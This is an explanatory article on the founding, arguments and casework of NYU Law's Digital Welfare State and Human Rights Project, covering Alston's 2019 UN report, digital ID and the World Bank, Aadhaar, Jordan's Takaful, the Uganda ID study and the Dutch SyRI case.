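# The Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project at NYU School of Law: Founding and Agenda

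## How the project was founded alongside the 2019 UN report

The Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project at New York University (NYU) School of Law studies what happens to people's rights when governments digitise and automate benefits, identity checks and other public services. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, which hosts the project, launched it in 2019 and used it to bring human rights organisations together with technical experts. That year Philip Alston, an NYU law professor who chaired the Center, wrote a report on the same subject for the United Nations General Assembly. The project and the report came out of the same body of work, and the lawyer Christiaan van Veen worked on both.

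Alston wrote the report as UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, a post he held from 2014 to 2020. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on a theme or a country. At an NYU forum described in NYU Law's *Digital Dystopia*, Alston said that he produced two thematic reports a year and that they could be "on almost any topic", because poor people feel almost every human rights violation more strongly. He had earlier worked on social rights as chair of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights from 1991 to 1998.

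Van Veen, the project's first director, was Alston's senior adviser on the whole poverty mandate from 2014 to 2018, then became his special adviser on new technologies. He kept an advisory role until 2020, according to Melbourne Law School's staff profile *Christiaan van Veen*. He had earlier practised telecoms, antitrust and media law at an Amsterdam firm, so he had some experience with technology regulation before he worked on poverty.

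Alston (2019), in *Extreme poverty and human rights*, the report to the General Assembly, applied the term "digital welfare state" to countries where digital data and technologies increasingly drive social protection and are used to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". Social protection here means public benefits and assistance for needs such as old age, disability, unemployment and poverty. Alston used "welfare" as shorthand for it, in a positive sense. The definition is critical as well as descriptive, because "punish", unlike "automate", implies a negative judgment. The Center uses the same seven verbs to describe what the project set out to investigate.

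Van Veen (2019) pointed out in *Why the Digitization of Welfare States is a Pressing Human Rights Issue* that the UN report concentrated on benefits and assistance, although a fully developed welfare state also covers healthcare, housing and education.

### The visits to the United States and the United Kingdom

Alston based the 2019 UN report partly on two country visits. The first was to the United States, from 1 to 15 December 2017. Technology was a side topic, which the UN report on the visit covers in a few paragraphs, mostly about homelessness and the criminal courts.

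Los Angeles and San Francisco had introduced "coordinated entry systems", which survey homeless people, score their vulnerability and match them to available housing. Alston acknowledged that the systems were well intended, for example in trying to reduce duplication between services. But many people who took the survey felt they were trading their privacy for a chance of housing. Many also feared that the police could see their answers, and after talking to officials and experts, Alston thought this fear might well be justified. Critics also told him that the systems drew money and attention away from the main problem, a shortage of housing.

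He welcomed the move to base pretrial detention on risk instead of wealth, but worried about the software meant to measure that risk. Its technical design could hide a political choice about how much risk a society accepts, and private vendors could refuse to disclose how their tools worked. He drew on written submissions, including one from Edward Felten and Ben Zevenbergen of Princeton University, who were both also involved in the events of 2019.

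Alston's visit to Britain, from 5 to 16 November 2018, made digital welfare much more central to his work. Van Veen remembers "the puzzled looks of many interlocutors" when he and Alston raised digital innovation in the benefits system. People wondered why a UN visit about poverty should take it up. But the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, held a meeting with Alston on the subject, according to Cardiff University's *Digital welfare in the UK* (2018).

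Most of the questions concerned Universal Credit, which merged six older benefits into one and was the first major British government service to be "digital by default". Claimants apply online and then deal with the authorities mainly through an online portal. Alston's statement at the end of the visit, which the United Nations (2018) issued on 16 November, described the problems with this in a section headed "A Digital Welfare State". A survey by the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit, had found that only 54 per cent of claimants could apply online without help, yet 95 per cent of claims came in online. Around a third of new claims failed before any payment. Alston suspected that the system's design caused many of these failures, though he gave no count.

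He described the automation behind the portal more precisely. Employers report earnings to the tax authority, which passes the data to the department, and the department's system automatically calculates each month's benefit. By the department's own account, about 2 per cent of the millions of monthly transactions were wrong, and 50 civil servants worked full-time on correcting them. The department trusted the computer by default, so a claimant with a pay slip proving the error could still wait weeks for the right amount.

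The United Nations report on the visit, dated 23 April 2019, included a separate section on this material. The UK Government replied on 30 May in *Comments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2019). It regretted the report's "inflammatory language and overtly political tone", rejected any suggestion that the reforms were deliberately punitive, and defended Universal Credit as the replacement for a failing system. This dispute was about motive and tone, while the figures for online claims and wrong transactions came from the department itself and are more reliable than Alston's interpretation of what the reforms were for.

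The term "digital welfare state" also came from the British visit. Alston was already using it in November 2018. On 27 June 2019, he and van Veen wrote in the *Guardian* about what "we term a 'digital welfare state'", in a passage that the Citizen's Basic Income Trust reproduced. The UN report later cited their article for the term.

### Berlin, Princeton and the call for submissions

In February 2019 Alston began consulting for a report on the subject. The Digital Freedom Fund hosted the first meeting, a one-day session in Berlin with 30 digital rights organisations from across Europe. *Digital rights are all human rights, not just civil and political* (McCully, 2019) describes the examples they brought of risk scores used to look for welfare fraud, compulsory biometric registration for people on benefits, and departments pooling their data. Groups like these had usually worked on privacy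 and free expression, and the meeting turned their attention to social security, housing and health. Some of the groups were already considering lawsuits.

The second meeting was larger, and its participants disagreed more. On 12 April 2019, Alston and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which Felten directed, held a day-long conference called "Social Protection by Artificial Intelligence". Its two panels covered the right to social protection and the right to an effective remedy. The speakers included a public policy manager from Google and a member of the European Court of Human Rights. Van Veen and Zevenbergen led the closing session.

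Alston told the audience that people who write principles for AI nearly always mention human rights, but as "a veneer to provide some legitimacy and not as a framework". According to Princeton University's *Panelists tell UN expert that artificial intelligence offers promise and peril* (2019), he also complained that governments use technology to narrow access to benefits and seldom ask how it could help the people who need them. Felten agreed that there were risks but warned against focusing only on them, because he saw "tremendous gains to be had if we do this wisely".

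Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued hardest for automation at the conference. According to van Veen and Zevenbergen's round-up, *Conference on Social Protection by Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed to the human officials who decide American disability claims. The fifteen busiest judges in one Dallas office granted anywhere from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent of claims, and for decades studies had suggested racial disparities in the awards. He argued that an algorithm should be judged by whether it does better than the people it would replace. This is a difficulty for a critique built on case studies of failed systems, which show that automation can do harm but don't compare it with the caseworkers who came before.

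Jennifer Raso of the University of Alberta had a different perspective. She had studied caseworkers in Ontario and saw the new tools as part of a very old practice, in which welfare offices short of money try whatever promises to streamline decisions. She doubted that privacy and transparency were the right things to argue over, because claimants have long had to hand over intimate details to stay eligible, and even a perfectly transparent decision doesn't help someone whose benefit is too small to live on.

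In May 2019 Alston opened the consultation to anyone who cared to write. He eventually counted some 60 submissions, from 22 governments and from civil society organisations, national human rights institutions, academics and individuals, in 34 countries altogether. Grace Tillyard, a doctoral researcher on placement with a London campaign group, went through the 56 that were public at the time for Privacy International's *We read all the submissions sent to the UN Special Rapporteur*. By her figures 31 came from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, 22 from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and three from regional or international bodies. Government bodies sent 17 of them. (That is five short of Alston's 22, more than the few late arrivals would easily explain, so the two probably sorted the senders differently.)

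The concern Tillyard heard most often was that automated systems could profile and punish claimants. One submission described a Chilean school meals programme in which children had to give fingerprints to get a free lunch. Privacy International also sent a submission and said it hoped the report would take up its recommendations. Because an open call mostly draws people with a grievance to report or a programme to defend, the 60 submissions are good evidence of the kinds of problem that arise, but not of how common they are.

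### Which came first

Alston's report is dated 11 October 2019. He submitted it after the UN's deadline "to reflect the most recent developments", according to its cover note. He presented it to the General Assembly on 18 October, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Privatization of public services and the risks to human rights*. Documents from 2019 suggest that the project was not a follow-up to this report, although short descriptions of the project often treat it as one.

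The earliest dated trace of the project is in the programme of the April conference, *CITP/UN Conference* (2019), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Van Veen's biography there introduces him as director of the "Digital Welfare State project" at the Center. The text around the biography still describes the UN report as in preparation, which suggests that the web page was not revised later, though it could have been. The project's full name appears in van Veen and Zevenbergen's round-up, written after the conference but before the report was out, and in the programme for a Washington workshop on 19 September, the National Academies' *Human Rights & Digital Technologies* (2019).

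In the first footnote of the 2019 UN report, Alston wrote that he had prepared it "in close collaboration with Christiaan van Veen", whom he identified as director of the "Digital Welfare States and Human Rights Project". The plural "States" suggests that the name was not quite settled. Two months later, van Veen wrote instead that the collaboration had been with the project. There may have been little difference in practice, because he was both Alston's special adviser and the project's director at the time. The documents do not show which hours he worked in each role.

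The project existed by 12 April 2019, six months before the report. It is unclear how developed it was by then, because the April biography gives van Veen a title but does not mention colleagues, funding or a programme of work. No launch announcement has turned up, and the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice gives only the year. If the Center has the year right, the project started between 1 January and 12 April 2019, around the time of the Berlin meeting. This is consistent with the Center's web page *Advancing Accountability*, which traces its work on the digital state to Alston's UN mandate. The mandate was five years old by then, and both country visits were over.

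### What the project took over in 2020

In his report, Alston admitted that he could not do justice to the written submissions in so short a text, and he promised to keep analysing them as part of his team's "ongoing work on the digital welfare state". The footnote to that promise links to van Veen's page at the Center. Alston was therefore already directing readers to NYU for the continuation of this work half a year before his mandate ended on 30 April 2020. The Center still lists the submissions among its resources.

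Van Veen also stayed on as the project's director after his UN advisory role ended in 2020. By April 2021, when he gave the talk announced in NYU Law's *Fearing the Future without Romanticizing the Past* (2021), he had extended the research he began under the mandate to countries as different as the Netherlands and Uganda.

In a farewell thread posted online as he left office, Alston also mentioned a plan to study digital welfare in Africa with Olivier De Schutter. De Schutter succeeded him as Special Rapporteur and still held the post when he reported to the General Assembly in *Extreme poverty and human rights* (De Schutter, 2025). The evidence for the plan is thin, since it rests on that thread, which survives only on a site that reposts threads. The project's team later wrote a joint report with two Ugandan organisations, one of the partnerships behind the Center for Human Rights and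 Global Justice's *Social rights disrupted*, but it is not clear whether this was the study Alston had in mind.

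## What the project argued about automation, welfare and rights

The project started from the argument of Alston's 2019 UN report, which treated the digital welfare state as a matter of politics as much as technology. Alston wrote that human rights groups working on technology had mostly concentrated on other issues, while welfare specialists tended to think of software as separate from policy. He wanted both groups to examine how digital systems affected the right to social security.

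### Six uses of technology

Alston distinguished six uses of technology in welfare systems. His examples and his later discussion of rights make the main concern with each use fairly clear, though he did not match each one to a single right.

One use is identity verification. In 2019 Kenya required everyone over the age of six, including refugees, to register for a national ID to get government services. It asked for biometric data including fingerprints, voice waves and DNA. After opponents sued, the High Court let registration continue for the time being, but only voluntarily, and barred the government from making benefits depend on it. Alston worried that people would have to give up their right to privacy to receive their right to social security.

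Governments also automate eligibility assessment. Ontario did so in 2014 with software based on an IBM package. The province's Auditor-General reported 1,132 cases of errors in eligibility decisions and payment amounts, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars. Caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get fair results for claimants, whose right to obtain and keep benefits was at stake. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, used this example in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020) to warn against cherry-picking. He had trouble finding the same problem in later Auditor-General reports and asked whether Ontario had fixed it. The case is good evidence of the harm a bad launch can do, but weaker evidence about automation in general.

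The best-known failure in benefit calculation and payment was Australia's "robo-debt" scheme. The government used automated data matching to send out vast numbers of debt notices, with very high error rates. Langford put the number of flawed notices at half a million. A false debt takes away income that the claimant has a right to. Alston also criticised electronic payment cards that shops could recognise as welfare cards, because they embarrassed users and let officials and companies monitor their spending.

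Fraud detection systems usually match records from different sources to find irregularities, as the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) did. Alston accepted that fraud and error can involve very large sums, but thought that governments often overstated them. He feared the loss of privacy, and also that officials could hold old inconsistencies against claimants, because digital records can last indefinitely. According to one submission, apparent fraud often results from confusion and complicated rules.

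Risk scoring predicts what a person will do or need from the behaviour of a larger group. Austria used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories that determined how much support job centres gave them. Alston thought such scores could reinforce discrimination, and a later example from Chile shows how. After a 2022 interview with the activist Paz Peña, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice described a system that scored children's risk of abuse or dropping out of school. It drew on databases about families who used public programmes, so richer families were largely missing. The developers acknowledged that it was worse at finding high-risk children in those families.

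The sixth use is communication with claimants. In Australia, jobseekers had to report their activities on an online dashboard, and a missed obligation could suspend their payments without a human decision. This makes decisions harder to understand and appeal. Alston argued that it also affects dignity, because a rigid system often takes no account of circumstances such as an urgent need to care for a relative.

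### Cuts under a neutral name

Alston's central claim was that governments often digitise benefits while cutting welfare budgets, restricting eligibility, and imposing tighter conditions and stronger penalties. He thought their term for this, "digital transformation", concealed political choices. He had learned of cases in which officials went digital without significant policy discussion, on the grounds that it was an administrative matter. He also thought accountability had been reversed, because applicants increasingly had to prove to the state, mostly online, that they deserved help, when the state should answer to citizens for an adequate standard of living.

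Alston supported the word "often" with examples, but he did not count how many digital reforms came with cuts, and a government can also cut benefits without digital systems. He expected critics to call the report one-sided and replied that digital welfare already had "a great many cheerleaders". That is a fair reason to concentrate on risks, but because of that focus the report can't establish whether the harms outweigh the gains.

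Langford agreed that automation was mostly about savings and efficiency, and he approved of the link Alston drew between new technology and older policies. But he objected that critics risked romanticising the human welfare office. Bureaucracies controlled, excluded and watched claimants long before anyone called them digital, and Norway was calculating housing benefits automatically in 1972. Human officials have their own "black box" of bias, custom, laziness and error. Langford wanted to minimise danger whether it came from a person or a machine, much as Coglianese had argued at the Princeton conference. Doing so would require data on how people and machines each handle the same benefit, which neither Alston nor Langford supplied.

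### What Alston wanted governments to do

Alston wanted every system to have a legal basis. SyRI initially had none, and India introduced its Aadhaar ID system without a legal framework. He pointed out that a government that skips legislation also skips the debate in which parliament and the public could have changed the system's design. He also asked for more transparency, especially about private companies, whose role in welfare systems can be hidden by confidentiality clauses and intellectual property rights.

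He also wanted claimants always to have "a genuine, non-digital option". In Britain in 2019, 11.9 million people, or 22 per cent of the population, lacked the digital skills needed for everyday life. He argued that governments should teach those skills, help people get equipment and internet access, and design systems with the people who will use them. Designers can get very basic things wrong, such as assuming that everyone has readable fingerprints, when years of manual labour can wear them down.

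He thought voluntary ethics codes for technology companies were no substitute for regulation, for the reason he had given at Princeton. Governments should instead make respect for human rights a legal duty. Finally, he wanted them to start from a different goal and ask how technology could help existing or larger welfare budgets improve people's standard of living. This is his least developed proposal. He suggested new ways of caring for people and helping them find work, but described no system that did either.

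Langford doubted that regulation would be enough and thought that human rights groups needed digital tools of their own. His example was a website that Australian campaigners used to automate complaints about robo-debt.

### The project's aims and the move to digital ID

The project put its own aims more openly. Four questions guide its interview and blog series, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Transformer States*:

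- What does digital transformation promise?
- Which political ideals and motives drive it, and who is involved?
- Which human rights concerns have emerged, and which should we expect?
- How should the human rights movement, governments, legislators, courts and wider civil society respond?

The questions could be answered in favor of digital government. But the Center says the series draws attention to cases of the problems that can arise, so the episodes are not a balanced sample.

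In autumn 2020 the project launched an initiative with a stricter standard. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Everyone Counts Initiative*, the digital transformation of the state succeeds only "if everyone's human rights are respected". By this standard, a system that helps most people but shuts out a few has failed. Langford had noticed similar reasoning in Alston's report and compared it to a Pareto improvement, the economist's term for a change that leaves nobody worse off. Few large public programmes would pass such a test, so it is more useful for finding the people a system has failed than for choosing between two imperfect systems.

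Everyone Counts also moved the project's agenda from benefits to digital ID, government systems that identify people by electronic records, often with biometrics. Alston had already observed that poorer countries were building these systems first and planned to use them to run social protection. People excluded from an ID system can lose much more than a benefit. In Uganda, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice noted, people needed the national ID for healthcare, voting, bank accounts and mobile phones. The project therefore extended its work to digital public infrastructure, the shared government platforms, such as digital ID and payments, that support other services.

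### "Economic identity" and the World Bank

The project's broadest criticism of digital ID was *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?* (Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, June 2022), a primer of over 100 pages. It concerned the World Bank, especially its Identification for Development (ID4D) initiative, which promotes identification systems.

The project objected to ID systems based on what it called "economic" or "transactional" identity. These systems establish that a person is unique, commonly with biometrics, so that the person can deal with government offices and companies. They usually do not establish legal status, such as whether someone is a citizen and what rights follow from that, so a stateless person could have an economic identity and remain stateless. Birth registration is more closely tied to legal status, because under human rights standards a state should settle a child's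 nationality as close to birth as possible.

The project held ID4D responsible for the spread of this model for several reasons. ID4D had described the problem as an "invisible billion" people without official identification and had presented digital ID as the solution. This gave the new systems legitimacy, according to passages of the primer quoted in Biometric Update's *Economic identity* (2022). The Bank also financed systems and was at the centre of a network of donors, foundations, governments and biometrics firms. It did not require biometrics, but it stressed their benefits throughout its documents, according to extracts in Naked Capitalism's *A Digital Road to Hell*. The project also suspected that the model appealed to the Bank because it let the Bank avoid political questions such as citizenship.

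This is a good case that ID4D helped spread the model. It is harder to say how many governments would have built similar systems anyway, since the primer lists other motives, including counter-terrorism and migration control.

The World Bank's case for digital ID starts with people who have no ID. Makhtar Diop, then its vice president for infrastructure, said that people who have IDs take them for granted, while a lack of identification "creates barriers for each individual affected". The Bank's *Inclusive and Trusted Digital ID Can Unlock Opportunities* (2019) connected this to the UN goal of legal identity for all by 2030, and added that good systems make government more transparent and efficient. The Bank's *The ID4D Initiative* also includes civil registration, the recording of births and deaths, in ID4D's remit. This partly answers the charge that the Bank ignores legal status, although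 the project's complaint was about which kind of system got the attention and money.

The Bank was also aware of the risk of exclusion. ID4D's 2018 annual report, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reports weigh potential positive and negative social impacts of digital ID*, warned that failed biometric checks could cut people off from critical services if they had no alternative. In a presentation of ID4D's 2025 data, Eichholtzer put the number of people without an ID at about 800 million, down from 1 billion in 2017. The drop is progress towards the Bank's goal, but the figures do not show how much ID4D contributed to it or whether the new IDs got people the services they needed.

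The World Bank does not seem to have published a reply to the primer. In September 2022 the project joined more than 70 organisations and individuals in an open letter, Privacy International's *Letter from global CSOs to the World Bank*. The signatories acknowledged that ID4D had been willing to talk, but said this had not led to meaningful changes. They asked for an independent review, and for the Bank to stop requiring or funding new ID systems until it had published a review of the existing evidence. A month later, Access Now's *Digital identity* (2022) criticised the lack of a session on digital ID in the civil society programme at the Bank's annual meetings. In February 2025 the Bank co-hosted a conference in Paris on digital ID and statelessness, according to Nationality for All's *Global Convening on Inclusive Digital ID Systems, Nationality, and Statelessness* (2025). The subject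 was close to the primer's main concern, but nothing indicates that the primer prompted the conference.

### Aadhaar

Much of this dispute is about Aadhaar, the Indian system that the project identified as the model for economic identity. India introduced it in 2009, and by 2019 it covered more than 1.2 billion people. Each resident gets a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, an iris scan and a photograph, and needs the number to claim many benefits and subsidies.

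Supporters often credited Aadhaar with over $11 billion in potential savings. Observers whom the project consulted found serious problems with the Bank's methods, according to the extracts in Naked Capitalism. In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, the computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee (2026) described a basic mistake in one widely cited savings figure from the Indian government. The economist Reetika Khera had traced the figure to its source and found that the total paid through the system had been mistaken for the amount of fraud prevented.

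Banerjee summarised two studies that provide better evidence. A randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh, covering about 19 million people, found that biometric smartcards reduced payment delays and the amount of money that did not reach the right person. Those cards belonged to a separate state programme that began before Aadhaar. A study of Aadhaar checks on subsidised food in Jharkhand found that corruption fell, but the rollout left 1.5 to 2 million people without their food entitlements at least some of the time.

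India's Supreme Court largely upheld Aadhaar in 2018, by four votes to one. Alston reported that the court accepted getting benefits to the right people as a legitimate aim and considered the intrusion on privacy minimal. The court also ruled that nobody would need Aadhaar for a bank account, a school place or a mobile phone connection, according to Devex's *India's Aadhaar ruling highlights debate over good digital identity*. The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act, partly because one number used everywhere lets organisations combine their records about a person.

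Banerjee wrote that the majority relied heavily on the claim that Aadhaar prevents duplicate identities, and thought this justified the scheme even if some genuine claimants lost out. That reasoning directly contradicts the principle of Everyone Counts. The factual claim has also weakened since then, because India's Comptroller and Auditor General found in 2022 that the system could still issue several numbers to one person, and that its advertised accuracy of 99.9 per cent was the ID authority's own figure.

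### Whether technology or policy does the harm

In November 2023 the project interviewed Hiba Zayadin of Human Rights Watch about Takaful, a Jordanian programme that pays poor families roughly $56 to $192 a month. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), Jordan launched it in 2019 with World Bank support, after economic reforms under International Monetary Fund loans had caused hardship and protests. The Intercept (2023) explained that there was not enough money for everyone in need, so the government had to choose who would receive it. It first checks that applicants are citizens living below the poverty line. An algorithm then estimates their income and wealth from 57 indicators and ranks them. The families it ranks as poorest get the money.

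Some of the indicators are unreliable measures of poverty. The algorithm treats high electricity use as a sign that a family is better off, but many poor families use more electricity because their homes are badly insulated. It also assesses people at one point in time, although their circumstances change. Owning a car less than five years old automatically disqualifies a family.

According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?* (2024), Zayadin said that even a technically perfect algorithm would do harm if the policy was flawed. She thought the mistake was ranking poor people at all. The Social Policy Association's *Digitising Social Protections* similarly attributed most of the exclusion in Takaful to targeting in general, but acknowledged that algorithms could add to it.

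One way to separate the effects of policy from those of automation is to imagine clerks applying the same rules on paper. They would still turn away Syrian refugees, who are ineligible because they are not Jordanian, and still run out of money. They could also make the same mistake about electricity bills. But they would not require an online application, and a family could more easily find out how they reached a decision. By this test, most of the harm in Jordan comes from policy.

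In other cases, the technology itself creates the problem. A fingerprint scanner may be unable to read a labourer's hands, a problem that a paper ration card did not have. Robo-debt had both causes, because officials decided to treat a data match as grounds for a debt, and automation let them do it to hundreds of thousands of people. In the extracts in Naked Capitalism, the primer also attributes some harms from digital ID to existing poverty and exclusion, and others directly to new technology such as biometrics.

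Human Rights Watch recommended replacing Takaful's ranking with universal support for people at vulnerable stages of life, such as old age, and estimated that this could cost less than 1 per cent of Jordan's GDP. This would remove the ranking's 57 indicators, but the government would still have to check people's identity and age, so the problems with digital ID could remain.

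## How the project gathered evidence and used it

### Transformer States

The interview about Takaful, on 28 November 2023, was the sixteenth episode of Transformer States, the public series that the project had started in September 2020. In each episode the team questioned a practitioner or academic, usually about one country's system. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice published a recording and a written summary, often with a transcript and further reading. Other practitioners and scholars wrote blog posts to go with the interviews. (The Center lists only fifteen interviews, so either the list or the numbering is off by one.)

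This format let the project cover many more countries than it could have studied itself. In February 2021 the subject was South Africa, where the social security agency had relied on a single private company to pay grants to 18 million people, which exposed them to debt and financial exploitation. A month later Chenchen Zhang, of Queen's University Belfast, discussed social credit in China. According to the Center's summary, it was a mix of separate programs, not the single national score for every citizen that Western reports often describe. The courts kept a blacklist of people who defaulted on judgments and barred them from planes and high-speed trains. The railway had its own list, with a six-month ban for smoking on a high-speed train. About a dozen cities were testing scores, mostly with minor benefits and few users.

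Interviews like these are useful for explaining how a system works and how it can go wrong. A failure that turns up in several countries is also less likely to be the fault of one incompetent agency. But cases chosen for their problems can't show how common those problems are. Langford thought that human rights fact-finding in general favored "the anecdotal and qualitative". The interviews also depend on other people's research. The project's information about Jordan, for example, came from Human Rights Watch.

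### The Uganda study

In Uganda the project helped to collect the evidence itself. In a Transformer States interview, Salima Namusobya, executive director of the Ugandan organisation Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER), explained how the work began. ISER first dealt with digital government when it monitored the Senior Citizens' Grant, which pays cash to people over 80. Its staff kept meeting people who were clearly old enough but received nothing. Some had struggled to get a national ID because scanners could not read their fingerprints, and others had the wrong date of birth on the register.

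ISER, the project and Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan digital rights group, then published a joint report, *Chased Away and Left to Die*, on 8 June 2021 (Cioffi, Kiira et al., 2021). It examined how the national ID, known as Ndaga Muntu, affected women's access to healthcare and older people's access to the grant. Between November 2020 and May 2021, the researchers spoke to at least 459 people in six districts and around Kampala, including 263 women and older people, 162 health workers and administrators, and 34 local officials. They also watched officials pay out the grant and reviewed laws, budgets and audits. They got no answers from the health ministry or from the National Identification and Registration Authority (NIRA), which runs the ID system. Teams from the two Ugandan organisations did the fieldwork, with help from NYU and funding from Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations.

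Interviewing health workers as well as patients strengthened the evidence, because the people who enforced the ID rule could confirm its effects. Public health centres had no single ID requirement until late 2019, when some began to demand an ID card. While the researchers were holding a focus group at one centre in February 2021, a pregnant woman arrived bleeding, and staff told her they would not treat her without the card. At another centre, health workers refused to treat a sick child whose mother had no card. They gave in only after the child had convulsions and an angry crowd gathered, and then stopped enforcing the rule strictly.

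These encounters involved little digital technology. Health workers copied ID numbers by hand into paper booklets, which stayed in a locked room, and the card worked like any other identity document. Most of the harm at health centres therefore came from the decision to require the card. Technology mattered more for the grant. Its managers picked beneficiaries from the central register, and local officials had no discretion to correct it. The register listed one blind 88-year-old man as nine years younger, just below the qualifying age. An earlier pilot of the grant had let people prove their age in several ways, including through their community.

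The study's best-known figure is that up to a third of Ugandan adults had no national ID card. Cioffi and colleagues calculated it by comparing official counts of issued cards with projections of the adult population:

| Date and source of the card count | Cards issued | Adults | Share without a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018, NIRA | 14.6 million | 18.1 million | 19% |
| 2019, Auditor General | 12.7 million | 18.9 million | 33% |
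| March 2020, Minister of Internal Affairs | 15.23 million | 19.7 million | 23% |

In 2019, for example, there were 12.7 million cards for 18.9 million adults, which left 33 per cent without one. Cioffi and colleagues said they could not guarantee the reliability of the official data. The total number of cards ever issued can't fall by almost two million in a year, so NIRA and the Auditor General must have counted differently, or one of them was wrong. The range from 23 to 33 per cent therefore reflects a disagreement between these two sources.

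Cioffi and colleagues also suggested that the share without a card might be rising. The 2018 and 2020 figures support this, since the number of cards grew by about 630,000 while the adult population grew by 1.6 million. But this comparison too depends on whether the two counts used the same method.

Even a perfect count of cards would not show how many people lost a service. Some adults without a card may never have needed to show it, while others lost the grant because their card had a mistake on it. The 263 accounts from the interviews show how exclusion happens, but they do not measure how common it is, because the researchers concentrated on people who had run into problems with the ID.

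There is better evidence on people over 80. Local officials had checked how many of them were unregistered or had errors on their IDs, and senior sources told the researchers that the preliminary total was at least 50,000, which would be about a quarter of the 197,700 people in the age group. In February 2022 the government said that 54,559 older people would miss the grant because they had no national ID, according to Nile Post's *Gov’t dragged to court over mandatory use of national IDs by elderly* (2022). The two figures may have come from the same exercise, and the earlier one included people whose IDs had errors. Still, the government's figure is evidence that the problem was widespread.

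The study was less persuasive on money. It put government spending on the ID system at at least $206 million over ten years, about as much as the budget of the ministry responsible for social development. The only published cost-benefit analysis, from a network at Makerere University in Kampala, estimated that the system was worth $42.6 million a year to the government, mostly through less duplication in voter registration and fewer "ghost workers" on the public payroll. Cioffi and colleagues doubted some of these savings. But if the estimate is roughly right, the benefits would cover even their higher figure for costs in about five years. Their better objection was that the analysis counted only the government's costs and benefits, leaving out what people lost when they could not get treatment or a grant.

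The work made digital ID one of ISER's core issues. Its staff began to compile lists of people without IDs and help them enrol, although ISER had not been a service charity. Namusobya advised other organisations to document what happens to people, because "without evidence, you can make as much noise as you like".

### The Dutch case against SyRI

The project had already taken part in a Dutch court case over the fraud detection system SyRI. Van Veen described how SyRI worked in an article for OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website. A 2014 law let central and local authorities share up to 17 broad categories of data to predict who was likely to commit benefit, tax or labour fraud. Once a minister had approved a project, a private foundation combined the data, replaced people's names with codes and ran a secret risk model. After obvious errors were removed, the minister reported the people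 rated high-risk to the authorities and entered their names in a register. The state did not have to tell them. The authorities used SyRI only in what they called "problem neighbourhoods".

Privacy groups and two prominent individuals sued the government over SyRI in early 2018. The country's biggest trade union joined them later that year and campaigned against the system in two poorer neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, which brought a surge of press coverage in the summer of 2019. That October, Alston filed an amicus brief he had prepared with the project. Such a brief offers the court expertise from someone who is not a party to the case. Alston focused on discrimination and surveillance in poor areas, and pointed out that similar systems aimed at tax fraud by better-off people had met fierce opposition and soon ended. *The Dutch SyRI Case*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, quotes his argument that because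 few welfare recipients commit fraud, they "have a right not to be singled out for disproportionately intrusive monitoring".

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state had a pressing need to detect fraud. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, largely because the system was so secret that neither the judges nor the people it affected could check it. The court cited Alston's brief on the risk of discrimination and stigma.

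That citation is good evidence that the judges took the brief seriously, but not that it decided the case, which had been about privacy from the start. The brief's arguments about social security were less likely to succeed because, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog, Dutch courts can't review acts of parliament against the constitution and generally can't apply international social rights directly. Van Veen gave much of the credit to the union, the press and the cooperation between privacy and welfare groups.

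Secrecy helped to defeat SyRI, but it also made discrimination difficult to prove, and the court found only a risk of it. Rachovitsa and Johann saw this as a wider problem. In a passage from *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, quoted in Blokker's *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (2026), they doubted that data protection and human rights law in their current form were well suited to addressing risks to particular groups.

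Van Veen called the judgment "a clear victory", but the project later became less optimistic. Its OpenGlobalRights article *Hollow rights victories?* compared SyRI with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. An algorithm had disproportionately flagged parents who were not Dutch nationals. The project described this algorithm and SyRI as separate systems, though Blokker treats the flagging as a use of SyRI. The government resigned over the scandal in early 2021, then returned with the same parties and prime minister. A bill before parliament at the time, which critics called "Super-SyRI", would have allowed algorithmic analysis of even more data.

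The project saw some progress, since the government had promised both a compulsory register of public algorithms and human rights assessments before their use. But the government may still want to build another system after a court strikes one down, and the project thought that campaigns against one algorithm at a time would not be enough while politicians still treated poor people and immigrants as suspects.

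### The Ugandan cases

ISER and Unwanted Witness first went to court before the Uganda study was finished. On 2 March 2021 the health minister announced that people would need the national ID to get a Covid-19 vaccine. The two organisations sued three days later, arguing that the requirement would exclude millions. On 9 March the ministry said it would also accept passports, driving licences and other documents, or confirmation from local council officials and village health teams.

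The Center said in its press release *‘Chased Away and Left to Die’* that a lawsuit "based on this research" had led to the reversal. The lawsuit probably helped, given the timing, and the research may have helped the organisations prepare it so quickly. But the ministry seems to have changed its policy before any ruling, and others may also have put pressure on it. The project was not a party to the case, so most of the credit for the legal action belongs to ISER and Unwanted Witness.

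The larger case, *ISER and others v. Attorney General*, began on 25 April 2022, when the two organisations and the Health Equity and Policy Initiative sued the government and NIRA in the High Court in Kampala. They challenged the parts of the Registration of Persons Act 2015 that made the national ID the only way to prove eligibility for the older people's grant, according to the Daily Monitor's *CSOs petition court to nullify IDs for elderly*. They also argued that the requirement kept women from public healthcare. In their press statement, Unwanted Witness and the other claimants said they wanted the court to make the government accept other forms of identification.

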